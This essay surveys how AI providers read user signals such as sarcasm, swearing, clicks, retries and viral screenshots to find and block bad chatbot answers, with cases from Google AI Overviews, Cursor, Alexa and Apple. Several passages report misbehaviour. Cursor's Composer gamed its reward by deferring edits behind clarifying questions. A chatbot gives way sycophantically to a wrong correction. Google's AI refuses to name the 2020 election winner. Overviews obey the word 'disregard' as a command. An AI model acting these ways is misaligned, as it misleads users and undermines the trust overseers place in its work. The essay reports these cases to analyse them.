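Some users rarely use the repairs that worked best. In *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, Illingworth (2026) applied the Stanford categories to 366 of his own sessions with Claude Code, a coding tool that the study had left out. When something went wrong, he challenged the model's reasoning 1.5% of the time and named a specific error 3.8% of the time. In 71.8% of cases, he told the model that it was wrong and left it to fix the problem. This is one professor's log, but it shows how a frequent user can make many complaints that give an engineer little to work with. Illingworth goes too far when he concludes that rewriting a prompt does not fix a broken conversation, because about four-fifths of the rewordings in the Stanford study had a productive or mixed outcome.

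### Mockery and sarcasm

Other users mock the answer. The traveller on the empty quay might write "Brilliant, I'll swim then" or ask whether the 19:40 is a submarine. Mockery can be a strong sign of failure, since people seldom ridicule an answer they believe. The provider receives the message even if the user never posts a screenshot on social media.

Sarcasm is hard to detect because the words can be identical to sincere praise. *BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, includes a five-point scale for how well users accept an answer. "Awesome" and "Thank you very much" are typical of the highest score, while sarcasm and insults get the lowest. "Awesome, thank you very much" could therefore score five or one. A detector needs to check whether the previous answer did what the user had asked and whether the user then repeats the request. In the ferry example, "I'll swim then"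 reveals the sarcasm. Without those words, the detector would need information that no boat had come.

The detector that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built never confused praise with complaints in their test, but the test contained only nine cases of praise, so this is weak evidence that it would recognise sarcasm. Even open abuse, which often contains obvious words, has been difficult to detect. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) tested detectors on abuse of three conversational systems, and all had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) below 90%. Today's models have a much better command of language, but neither test measures how often they recognise sarcasm about their own answers. Neither the five feedback categories nor the *BoRP* scale treats mockery separately, and it is unclear whether any large provider runs a detector built for it.

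Insults are easier to spot, but they often have nothing to do with a bad answer. An insult in the first message, for example, can't be a reaction to an answer. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) raises the possibility that people who swear at machines are sometimes just playing. It cites an earlier finding that about 10% of the words people typed to Jabberwacky, a chatbot made for entertainment, were related to insults or offensive language. Cercas Curry and colleagues found that abuse of conversational systems targeted the system's persona and was more often sexual than the abuse in other datasets.

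The rate of toxic language also varies by platform. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, 11% to 13% of Grok conversations contained toxic language, compared with 3% to 4% for Perplexity. The researchers attribute the gap to how each platform is designed and used, so it isn't evidence that Grok gives three times as many bad answers.

### Do chatbots fix fewer profane complaints?

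In late 2026, several news outlets reported that swearing at a chatbot makes it less likely to fix a problem. The figures come from a report by the analytics company Searchable, not from an academic paper. Searchable examined 8 million messages that Americans had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. A third of the users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot, and 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory, according to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*

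24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that 31% of users' profane complaints were resolved by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of their calm, clear corrections. 35% of the profane complaints and 24% of the calm corrections remained unresolved. 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, gives success rates of 24% for rude users and 35% for calm ones, but seems to have mistaken the unresolved shares for the resolved ones.

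Caddy (2026), in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, suggests that rudeness could be making the answers worse. The difference could also arise because people tend to swear after several failed attempts, when the chatbot can't solve the problem. A calm, clear correction may also contain more information than a curse. Ruder wording had the opposite effect in a Penn State experiment, where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 50 multiple-choice questions more accurately as they became ruder, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. That experiment tested first questions, not complaints. A better test of Searchable's finding would send the same complaint about the same bad answer with and without the swearing.

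What came before the swearing is more useful to a company looking for bad answers. 葉 reports that 52% of the abusive messages followed ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misread requests, and 8% followed refusals or lecturing. If these figures are right, a reviewer who opened a conversation at the point of swearing would find an apparent failure about half the time. Many of those failures would still be unresolved, which is a reason to review them early. The refusals need separate treatment because the chatbot may have been right to refuse. Shao and colleagues also found that some users responded to refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority to get what they wanted.

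The amount of swearing is a poor measure of how often a chatbot fails. In a survey covered by TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration, although 75% were satisfied with their most recent interaction. Estimates of how many people do this also vary widely. *Men insult AI bots*, from heise online, reports that only 6% of 1,005 respondents to a survey by the German industry association Bitkom had insulted their chatbot. The two surveys asked about different behaviour, and people may not remember or admit everything they type.

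Company rules may also change how people write. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited sustained and needless abuse of its models. If users swear at Claude less after that date, they may just be more careful, even if its answers are no better.

### Silence, misplaced thanks and wrong corrections

Many failures draw no complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with conversations from a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators had already marked the errors. A sample of 100 conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 reactions to them, so users let at least 37 errors pass. Users may object more often now, since the researchers found over twice as much negative feedback in the newer collection.

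Some users notice the failure but give up politely. A detector that relies on vocabulary may classify "OK, thanks anyway" as praise. Other users change the subject. The *BoRP* scale treats a jump to an unrelated topic as neutral, while Shao and colleagues count it as abandonment if it follows friction. They could not count users who closed the chat and never returned to it.

Users who believe a false answer have no reason to object. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 35.5% of respondents rarely or never checked chatbot answers, and another 34.6% only sometimes did. About nine in ten nevertheless said checking was mostly or fully their own responsibility.

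A user can also "correct" an answer that was right. Suppose the chatbot correctly gives 18:10 for the ferry, but the traveller has last summer's timetable and insists on 19:40. The chatbot apologises and changes its answer, and he thanks it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) lists such sycophancy among the known faults of conversational AI. The transcript contains a specific correction, an admission of error and a satisfied user, all of which support the wrong time. An LLM judge that treats the apology as evidence of an error would mark the good answer as bad. The reviewer therefore needs to check both times against the ferry operator's page.

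Politeness toward chatbots also varies between groups. KTVZ reports on a YouGov survey in which women in Italy, India and Germany were consistently more courteous to AI than men, while Singapore had virtually no gap. Within the United States, Searchable found the most derogatory language in Nevada, at 22.7 words per 10,000, and about half as much in New Jersey. Chatbots are unlikely to give people in Nevada twice as many bad answers, but a detector that relies on rudeness would flag more failures there. It might also miss failures when people object gently or in a language it handles badly. A provider can reduce this problem by comparing each group's complaint rate with its own past rate, so that a sudden rise stands out even where people rarely complain.

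## Clicks, retries and departures

Most users do not rate or comment on an answer, but they all do something next, such as copying it, asking for another version, clicking a source or closing the page. The provider can log all of these actions, but each can follow a good answer or a bad one.

| Behaviour | Good reading | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer | The user wants to use it | The user wants to check it elsewhere or make fun of it |
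| Regenerating it (asking for another answer to the same request) | The user liked the first poem and is curious about a second | The first answer missed the point |
| Editing it | The user is adapting a sound draft | The user is repairing mistakes |
| Accepting a code suggestion | The code does what the programmer wanted | The programmer has overlooked a bug |
| Clicking a source | The user wants to read more | The user doubts the answer |
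| Leaving | The user has what he came for | The user has given up |
| Returning | Earlier answers were useful | The problem is still unsolved |

Search engines have long dealt with this ambiguity by combining signals and averaging them over many people. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) studied the direct answers on search results pages, using measures such as the average time people spent on an answer's source page and the share of searches that ended without a click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) notes that many chatbots produce hardly any clicks, and examines mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes. Providers could already record mouse movements on a large scale, but few users have eye trackers.

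### Position bias

Clicks depend on where a link appears as well as on how good it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* describes an eye-tracking study in which people searching with Google usually looked at the top two results and were much more likely to click the first than any other. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* cites a 2005 finding that moving a result up the page immediately brings it more clicks, even if it is irrelevant to the query. This *position bias* means that a search engine that learned from raw click counts would tend to keep results at the top because they were already there.

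A partial solution is to compare results that the same person saw. People usually read from the top down, so someone who clicks the third result has probably seen the first two and passed them over. But these comparisons always favour the lower result, so an engine could satisfy all of them by reversing its ranking. *Minimally Invasive Randomization* therefore proposes randomising part of the order. If two neighbouring results swap places for half of the users, and one of them gets more clicks overall, its position can't be the reason.

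An AI summary at the top of the page also benefits from position bias, so if many people read it, the reason may be its placement as much as its content.

### Leaving with the answer

Someone who asks Google for the date of the next full moon may read it on the results page and leave without clicking anything. Reid, the head of Google Search, uses this example in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) to explain why some searches end there. Search researchers call leaving satisfied without a click *good abandonment*, and in a click log it looks the same as giving up.

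Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, tried to distinguish users at Microsoft who left a search satisfied from those whose search had failed. Trained judges watched video recordings of search sessions, studied what people had typed, clicked and scrolled past, and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click successful, so counting all of these as failures would have been wrong more than half the time. They judged 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click unsuccessful. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these rates do not represent ordinary searches.

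The researchers then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from a combination of signals in the logs alone. After a click, a long stay on the chosen page suggests success, unless the user then goes back and struggles to reword the query. Without a click, the signs of success are spending time on the results page, not scrolling down straight away and not rephrasing the query. Time on the results page can therefore count for or against an answer, depending on whether the user is reading or still searching.

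On searches without a click, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 45% for an earlier rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing would give 50%. The model is far from reliable on a single search, but it can be useful in A/B tests, which average over many searches. In one test of a new ranking model, clicks went up but fewer people seemed to find their answer on the results page. The change would have looked like a clear improvement from clicks alone, but Microsoft investigated further instead of releasing it immediately.

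*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that measured how much AI summaries affect departures. 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. It hid Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, from one group and left Google unchanged for another. (It sent a third group to Google's chatbot-like AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or got around the extension.) About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. In those searches, participants clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 when it didn't. In a later summary of the research, Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8% and the increase in searches without any click at 34.5%.

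Participants with and without Overviews nevertheless rated their search experience similarly, so a rise in departures without a click is poor evidence that satisfaction has risen or fallen. Clicks fell mainly when the Overview was at the top of the page, as position bias would predict.

### How Google decides where AI Overviews appear

Google uses people's behaviour to decide which searches get an Overview. Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, described the process in a CNN interview, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Google's Evolving Search with AI and Chatbots (Full Transcript)*. Google tests Overviews on a certain kind of question and measures whether people click on them, engage with them or value them. If people don't, it stops showing Overviews for that kind of question and, over time, applies the result to similar ones.

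Stein's example is a search for the name of a new quarterback. People who look up an athlete are more interested in photos, a short description, social media pages and articles, so few engage with an Overview and Google stops showing it. Google also personalizes some results, but Stein called this a smaller adjustment, because the company wants results to be as consistent as possible.

This kind of withdrawal can remove bad answers, but only by accident, because it applies to a whole type of question. A false Overview about one quarterback would disappear along with accurate ones about the others, while a false Overview on a topic where people like Overviews would stay.

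Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement* concludes that engagement largely determines where Overviews appear. In a later interview, covered in the same outlet's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that Google also holds back an Overview if it expects the quality to be low, and that better models have allowed it to cover more questions. She described more frequent visits to Search as a key sign of success.

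Stein said that Google has "lots of metrics" for engagement, without listing them. Clicks alone can't be enough, because someone who reads the date of the full moon in an answer has no reason to click. Google has defined one related measure, the *quality click*. Reid uses the term for a click after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results page, which is typically a sign of interest in the website. But the length of a visit doesn't always show whether the page helped. Ten minutes spent reading an outdated ferry timetable would count as a quality click, while a traveller who sees the right time in the first line of the operator's page and goes straight back wouldn't be counted.

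Reid claimed in 2025 that the average quality of clicks had risen, and linked this to AI answers. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no such effect. According to PPC Land, people with and without Overviews did not differ meaningfully in how often they used the back button, how often they left a website within ten seconds without doing anything there, or how long they stayed. The experiment is better evidence than Reid's claim, because Reid gave no figures and compared one year with the previous one, and much else about search may have changed between them. However, the experiment's participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer, and people may behave differently on phones.

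Even with a perfect measure of engagement, Google would know only whether people find an Overview useful, not whether it is accurate. CNN's interviewer, Claire Duffy, described watching her dentist search for a comparison of two toothpastes. The dentist opened the Overview and studied it, which is the sort of behaviour that would keep the Overview on the page. But Duffy noticed that it had mixed up the brands, describing one and linking to the other. A wrong answer can also attract attention because it is wrong, as the Overviews that people mocked in 2024 and 2026 did.

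Google checks accuracy separately. Stein said his team runs many test questions through the system, examines why mix-ups like the toothpaste one occur, and reads the thumbs-down reports. Clicks on the sources could provide another clue, but few users open them. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks.

### When Cursor should show nothing

Google stops showing summaries for a type of question after people ignore them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Tab model to make a similar decision about whether to show each suggestion. The model tries to predict a programmer's next change to the code, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on what people accept. Bad suggestions distract programmers, so it is better to show nothing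 when their next change is impossible to guess.

An older solution is a separate filter. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found one in GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked suggestions that scored below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change the model itself.

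They illustrate the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one -0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* - 0.25(1 - *p*) = *p* - 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. With a 10% chance, the expected reward is -0.15, so the model should show nothing. The break-even point is *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the reward for an accepted suggestion and *b* is the penalty for a rejected one. Here it is 25%, and Cursor can move it by changing either score. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic to discourage guessing in tests, but they apply it to the chance that an answer is right rather than the chance that a user presses Tab to accept it.

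Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Training also needs fresh data, because reactions to an old version do not show how people will respond to the new one. So Cursor released a new version to users, collected their reactions and began the next training step within one and a half to two hours.

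The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers had far fewer interruptions from suggestions they didn't want. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300 (an invented rate), the new model would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

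Whether programmers accept a code suggestion depends on more than its quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that they accept more outside working hours and in certain editors. Rejections can be misleading too. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently "blind dismissals", which provide no information about the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only when the programmer does something deliberate, such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor, because these actions are more likely than continued typing to indicate frustration.

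A model can also raise its acceptance rate without becoming more helpful. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code, which is a better test because programmers have had time to run the code and delete what doesn't work.

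Cursor uses a similar signal for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on users' reactions made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

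### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

A retry can be more useful than a rejection because the second attempt may contain the solution. Amazon used retries to repair failing requests to its voice assistant Alexa several years before ChatGPT appeared. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, give the example of a user whose request for the band Imagine Dragons reached Alexa as "play maj and dragons", an artist it couldn't find. Some users gave up, while others repeated the name more clearly and got their music. Amazon wanted Alexa to learn from the successful retries so that other users wouldn't have to repeat themselves.

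The researchers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the previous one. They counted a session as a failure if the user interrupted with a word like "stop" or left after Alexa could not do what they asked, and as a success otherwise.

The researchers used these sessions to estimate how often each request led to each other request and how often each one succeeded. As an invented example, suppose 60% of people whose request is transcribed as "maj and dragons" then ask for "imagine dragons", and 90% of those second requests succeed. Rephrasing then works for 54% of the people who started with "maj and dragons". If the original request succeeds only 5% of the time, Alexa should replace it. The real calculation also includes routes with several retries. Alexa stored such pairs and made the substitutions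 before interpreting later requests. The system updated its list every day and blocked substitutions that did worse than the original wording.

In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the substitutions reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the release, substitutions that significantly improved results outnumbered those that significantly worsened them by 11.8 to one. This is strong evidence that user behaviour can be used to repair a deployed system. However, Amazon detected failures by running another model on the requests and Alexa's responses, so the count may omit failures that this model didn't detect.

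Some of the bad substitutions came from treating every session without an obvious failure as a success. Alexa learned to replace requests for Lil Wayne's album *Carter five* with requests for *Carter four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the first request had often failed for a while, so people had asked for something similar instead. The logs recorded the second request as a success, and Alexa then made the same substitution for people whose first request would have worked.

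The substitutions also distorted the data Alexa kept learning from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan et al., 2022) describes a request for the song "Team" that Alexa misheard as "play theme". Once Alexa had learned to substitute the right song, users stopped retrying, and "play theme" began to look like a successful request. The system then dropped the substitution, the failures returned, and it had to relearn it. The researchers solved this by recording when Alexa had made a substitution and comparing the results of the same request with and without it. The new version had up to 31.22% fewer failures than the old one.

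When a provider blocks a bad answer, complaints about it stop, so a system that uses only recent complaints may wrongly treat the block as no longer necessary.

### When the user cannot tell

Alexa's users could tell within seconds when it played the wrong song, and programmers often find out soon whether their code runs. People who ask for a fact often have no similar way to check the answer.

Suppose one traveller reads in an AI Overview that the last ferry leaves at 18:10, and another reads that it leaves at 19:40. Both pause over the answer, scroll no further and close the page. Microsoft's model would probably classify both searches as successful. Better training on the same data wouldn't help, because the judges who labelled it also inferred success from users' behaviour rather than asking them.

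The second traveller's behaviour changes only that evening, when he searches for a hotel from the quay. Microsoft ends a session after 30 minutes without activity, so his search starts a new session, and nothing in the log links it to the false ferry time. If he finds a room quickly, the new session counts as another success.

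## Public ridicule and the quick removal of mocked answers

The traveller who missed the ferry might post a screenshot of the false time next to a photo of the empty quay. The post shows the company what its answer led to, which its logs don't. Once the post reaches someone who can act on it, often through a journalist who asks the company for comment, an employee repeats the query to see whether the answer still appears, looks for the cause and decides how to stop it. Google uses errors exposed this way to improve its systems, according to a statement published by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

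Public ridicule can work very quickly. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) appeared at 3:08 pm on 22 May 2026 and described AI Overviews that treated certain search words as instructions. Five minutes later, the site added a statement from Google that a fix was on its way. Google had presumably received the question earlier, but a fault that shows up only in ratings could take weeks to get that much attention. A screenshot can also make a fault obvious without statistical analysis, as when an answer suggests putting glue on a pizza.

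People choose which answers to share by how funny they are rather than how much damage they do. A ferry time that is wrong by 90 minutes can strand a traveller and still be too dull to share, while advice to eat rocks is funny but few people would follow it. The number of posts is also a poor measure of how often a fault occurs, because thousands of people can share one screenshot and then type the same query to check it.

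Screenshots are easy to fake, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking one. Even a real screenshot may leave out the user's location, the version of the system and any earlier messages, which could have asked the chatbot to say something silly. The provider can check its logs to see whether the chatbot gave the answer, but outsiders can only repeat the query, and they may get a different answer each time.

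### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and within weeks people were mocking them on social media. The most famous one suggested that people "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to stop cheese from sliding off a pizza (Roytburg, 2024, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*). Others recommended eating rocks for their minerals and running with scissors as exercise.

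Google published a diagnosis the same month. It said Overviews rarely make things up, because the system is built to show only information that top search results support. It blamed most errors on misread queries, misread web pages or a lack of good pages on the topic. The glue answer came from the last two causes and a poor choice of source, as Overviews had repeated sarcastic forum posts as if they were serious advice.

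The answer about eating rocks came from what search specialists call a *data void*, a topic with very few reliable pages. Almost nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any websites discussed the question seriously. One of the few pages that addressed it was a satirical article republished by a geological software company. The Overview summarised the article and linked to it.

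Google had tested the feature before launch with deliberate attacks, samples of typical queries and a share of live searches. Typical queries aren't about eating rocks, so the tests had little chance of finding this fault.

Google also reported a very large number of faked screenshots. Some showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, but Google said those Overviews had never appeared. It encouraged people to check by running the searches themselves. This check was of limited use because Google was also removing real errors, so a missing Overview could mean either that the screenshot was fake or that Google had already removed the answer.

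Google made more than a dozen technical changes and described several of them. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries so that they would no longer trigger an Overview, limited the use of satire and humour, and reduced the use of posts by ordinary users where they could give misleading advice. It also stopped showing Overviews for some queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened its existing restrictions on health topics. It already aimed not to show Overviews for serious news.

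Google said it looks for patterns rather than only fixing queries one by one. It also removed individual Overviews that broke its content policies, and it found such violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an Overview. That figure doesn't measure how often Overviews were wrong, because the policies cover content such as harmful or obscene material. An Overview with the wrong ferry time would probably comply with them.

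Google did not publish error rates from before and after the changes. It may have reduced errors partly by giving fewer answers. Roytburg cites research by BrightEdge, a marketing company, in which the share of searches with an Overview fell from 84% to 15%. Google disputed these figures and said BrightEdge's queries did not represent ordinary searches.

### How news coverage brought the glue back

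The glue answer persisted after at least some of these repairs. In June 2024, Roytburg reported that The Verge, a technology news site, had found the Overview still giving the same answer when someone asked Google how much glue to add to pizza. The Overview now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake.

Few websites had discussed glue as a pizza ingredient before May 2024, but the coverage filled this data void with articles from many well-known news sites that quoted the advice to mock it. Restrictions on satire and forum posts would not exclude these articles. A system that extracts the quoted advice without the surrounding mockery will repeat the error and cite a more respectable source for it.

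Fortune's reporters then tried several searches about pizza, cheese and glue, and got no Overview. Roytburg suggests that Google may have noticed the problem and adjusted the system. Google may instead have already blocked some wordings but missed the one The Verge used. Either way, a provider should repeat its tests after press coverage of an error, because the pages the system draws on will have changed.

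### A searched word treated as a command

Two years later, people who searched Google for "disregard", probably to find out what it means, got the reply "Understood. Message disregarded", according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). "Ignore", "stop" and "remember" caused similar problems. The dictionary definition was still on the page, but below the Overview and a large blank space. The reply was a bad answer because it did not respond to the request, even though it made no false claim about the world.

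Google said that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. It told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the new version of Search it had announced that week. In June, its head of search confirmed that the system had treated "ignore" as a command, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). Language models are prone to this mistake because they receive the provider's instructions and the user's words as one stretch of text, so a single word such as "disregard" can look like another instruction.

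By the afternoon of 22 May, the day of the Android Authority report, Google had stopped showing an Overview for "disregard", according to TechYes' *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026), a repost of a Verge report. The page instead began with news stories about the bug. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) found that people had to scroll past either an Overview or a grid of articles to reach the dictionary links. So the fix removed the embarrassing reply but did not return the definition to the top of the page.

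The fault may also have lasted longer for other words. Bode (2026), in *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election*, recalls that Google still mishandled searches for words like "disregard" and "skip" in June. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reported in October that an Overview could respond to a mistyped search by suggesting that "your message" might be a typo or random keyboard input. This reply is more sensible than "Message disregarded", but the system was still treating a search as a chat message.

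### Apple and the BBC

Apple had a similar problem with false news summaries, but could not solve it by blocking particular words. Its AI system condensed several iPhone notifications into one. In December 2024, it summarized BBC notifications with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, and more false summaries followed. In January 2025, Apple suspended the feature for all news and entertainment apps.

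The complaint was influential because the false headline appeared under the BBC's name and so damaged a news organisation as well as misleading readers. Apple had no query to block because users had not asked a question. It also could not list the bad summaries in advance, because each one combined notifications that were only minutes or hours old, so it withheld the accurate summaries too.

### Six ways to stop an answer without retraining

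A provider can intervene at several points between the user's question and the answer on the screen without changing the model. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a company that already has the necessary tools.

| Method | Speed | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a query | Minutes to hours | One wording and perhaps close variants | Paraphrases get through |
| Withhold answers for a class of queries | Hours to days | Every query that the system assigns to the class | Good answers disappear |
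| Exclude a source | Hours | Every answer that would have used the page or site | Another page repeats the claim |
| Filter outputs | Hours for a word list, weeks for a trained filter | Every answer that matches, whatever the question | The filter misses new wordings or blocks warnings |
| Edit the system prompt | Hours, plus testing | Every conversation | The model ignores the instruction or applies it too widely |
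| Restore the previous model | Hours to days | Everything that the new model changed | Old faults return and improvements are lost |

A provider can block individual queries by comparing each new question with a list and skipping the AI answer if it finds a match. To block a whole class of queries, such as health questions or nonsense, it needs a classifier that recognises them. Google also uses this kind of control to stop showing AI Overviews for types of search where people ignore them.

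Excluding a source helps only if the system looks up pages before it answers, because it doesn't remove a falsehood that the model learned in training. The provider also has to be right about what caused the bad answer. In July 2026, many people complained that Google's AI gave different styles of answer to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google blamed the websites its AI had drawn on. If that was the cause, different sources might make the two answers more alike. But Google's system had chosen those pages and written the summaries, so similar contrasts could appear on other topics.

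An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it, and can catch advice to put glue on pizza no matter how the user phrased the question. A simple filter that searches for "glue" near "pizza" would also block "Do not put glue on your pizza", so the provider needs one that can distinguish a recommendation from a warning. A language model can usually do this, but checking every answer adds cost and delay.

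Editing the system prompt is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. An engineer might add "Never recommend putting anything inedible in food", and the model might then stop suggesting skewers for kebabs. Restoring an earlier model has more predictable effects because the provider has already seen it in use. During the GPT-4o episode in April 2025, OpenAI first edited the prompt and then restored the earlier version. Restoring an earlier model removes a fault only if a later update introduced it.

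### How much to block

Suppose 1,000 searches a day bring up the glue answer, and 150 of them use the exact words "cheese not sticking to pizza" (the numbers are invented). Blocking that query stops 15% of the bad answers. The other 850 still reach people who ask why their toppings slide off, how to keep mozzarella in place or how much glue to use.

Google could instead withhold Overviews for all searches that mention both pizza and cheese. If there are 50,000 of these a day, including 900 of the 1,000 searches that bring up the glue answer, the block stops 90% of the bad answers. But it also removes 49,100 other Overviews, most of them good recipes and cooking tips. This broad block has a precision of 1.8% and a recall of 90%, compared with 100% and 15% for the narrow one.

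An output filter might do better than either. If it blocked 950 of the 1,000 glue answers and 50 harmless ones, perhaps about edible glue for cake decorations, its precision and recall would both be 95%. But it would not block answers that recommend eating rocks. Engineers can write such a filter only after they know which mistake to look for, whereas a broad block can also stop errors that nobody has reported.

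A broad block hurts users more in some products than in others. Someone who searches for a pizza recipe and gets no Overview still has a page of links, while a chatbot blocked from discussing pizza leaves the user with nothing. A block also does more harm when the question has a short, certain answer, such as who won a past election.

### Who won the 2020 election?

Google blocked election questions broadly in 2024. Its chatbot, Gemini, told users that it could not help with "elections and political figures right now" and suggested Google Search, Fortune (2024) reported on the day of the US presidential election. Google also restricted AI Overviews. The caution made sense for results that could change by the minute, but Google had told reporters that Gemini avoided all election results worldwide, so the chatbot would not even confirm that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump in 2020, according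 to The Decoder.

The same refusal appeared in AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, in October 2026. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) describes how the writer Charles C. Mann asked it who had won in 2020 and in 2024, in two queries about a minute apart that differed by one digit. AI Mode named Trump as the 2024 winner, but for 2020 it told Mann to consult official results and certified documents. Another writer found that it also named Trump as the winner in 2016. Trump has long claimed that he won in 2020, so many people suspected that Google was trying to please him.

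Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, reconstructed the timing. The first screenshots appeared on Bluesky shortly after 11:30 pm Eastern time on Tuesday, 27 October. Google's news account replied a little after 1 pm on Wednesday that the refusal "isn't the most helpful response on Search". By 6:35 pm, about 19 hours after the first screenshots, AI Mode named Biden when Molloy tried it. The fix did not reach everyone at once. Bode got the right answer on Wednesday, but others told him they still saw the refusal. On Thursday morning, AI Mode named the winners of both the 2020 and 2024 elections for Bickerton.

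Google said its systems check election answers against news articles or Associated Press data for recent races, and against historical records for older ones. It said there had been a "technical gap" for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. Molloy's best guess is that the check failed and the system then sent people elsewhere instead of answering. If so, a safeguard against false answers caused a bad answer by stopping the system from naming a long-settled winner.

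Some of the evidence fits this account. One of the first screenshots showed a refusal to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for reelection. But reporters who connected through other countries, including Canada and Taiwan, got direct answers about 2020, and Google did not explain why. The check may run only for users in the United States. Bode thought the pattern pointed to a deliberate choice but allowed that it could have been a mistake. Molloy points out that nobody outside Google can verify which it was.

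Over-suppression is harder to notice when the provider shows nothing. Users can't give a thumbs-down to a missing Overview, and those who have never seen one for that query don't know that anything is missing. Comparing similar queries can reveal it. The Independent searched for "is trump in cognitive decline" and got a message that no Overview was available, while the same question about Biden produced a summary. Google replied that its AI features "won't show a response to every query". The comparison doesn't show why the two queries were treated differently. Providers could test many such pairs themselves, changing only the year, the name or the party, to find these differences before the public does.

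A provider can also hold back part of an answer. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI products respond to voters' questions, found that Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. The change seemed more pronounced for election questions. Links avoid the risk of a false summary, but these lists offered no guidance and did not consistently direct voters to official state sources, so a voter asking where to register would have had to work out which link to trust.

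### What the Munich court ordered

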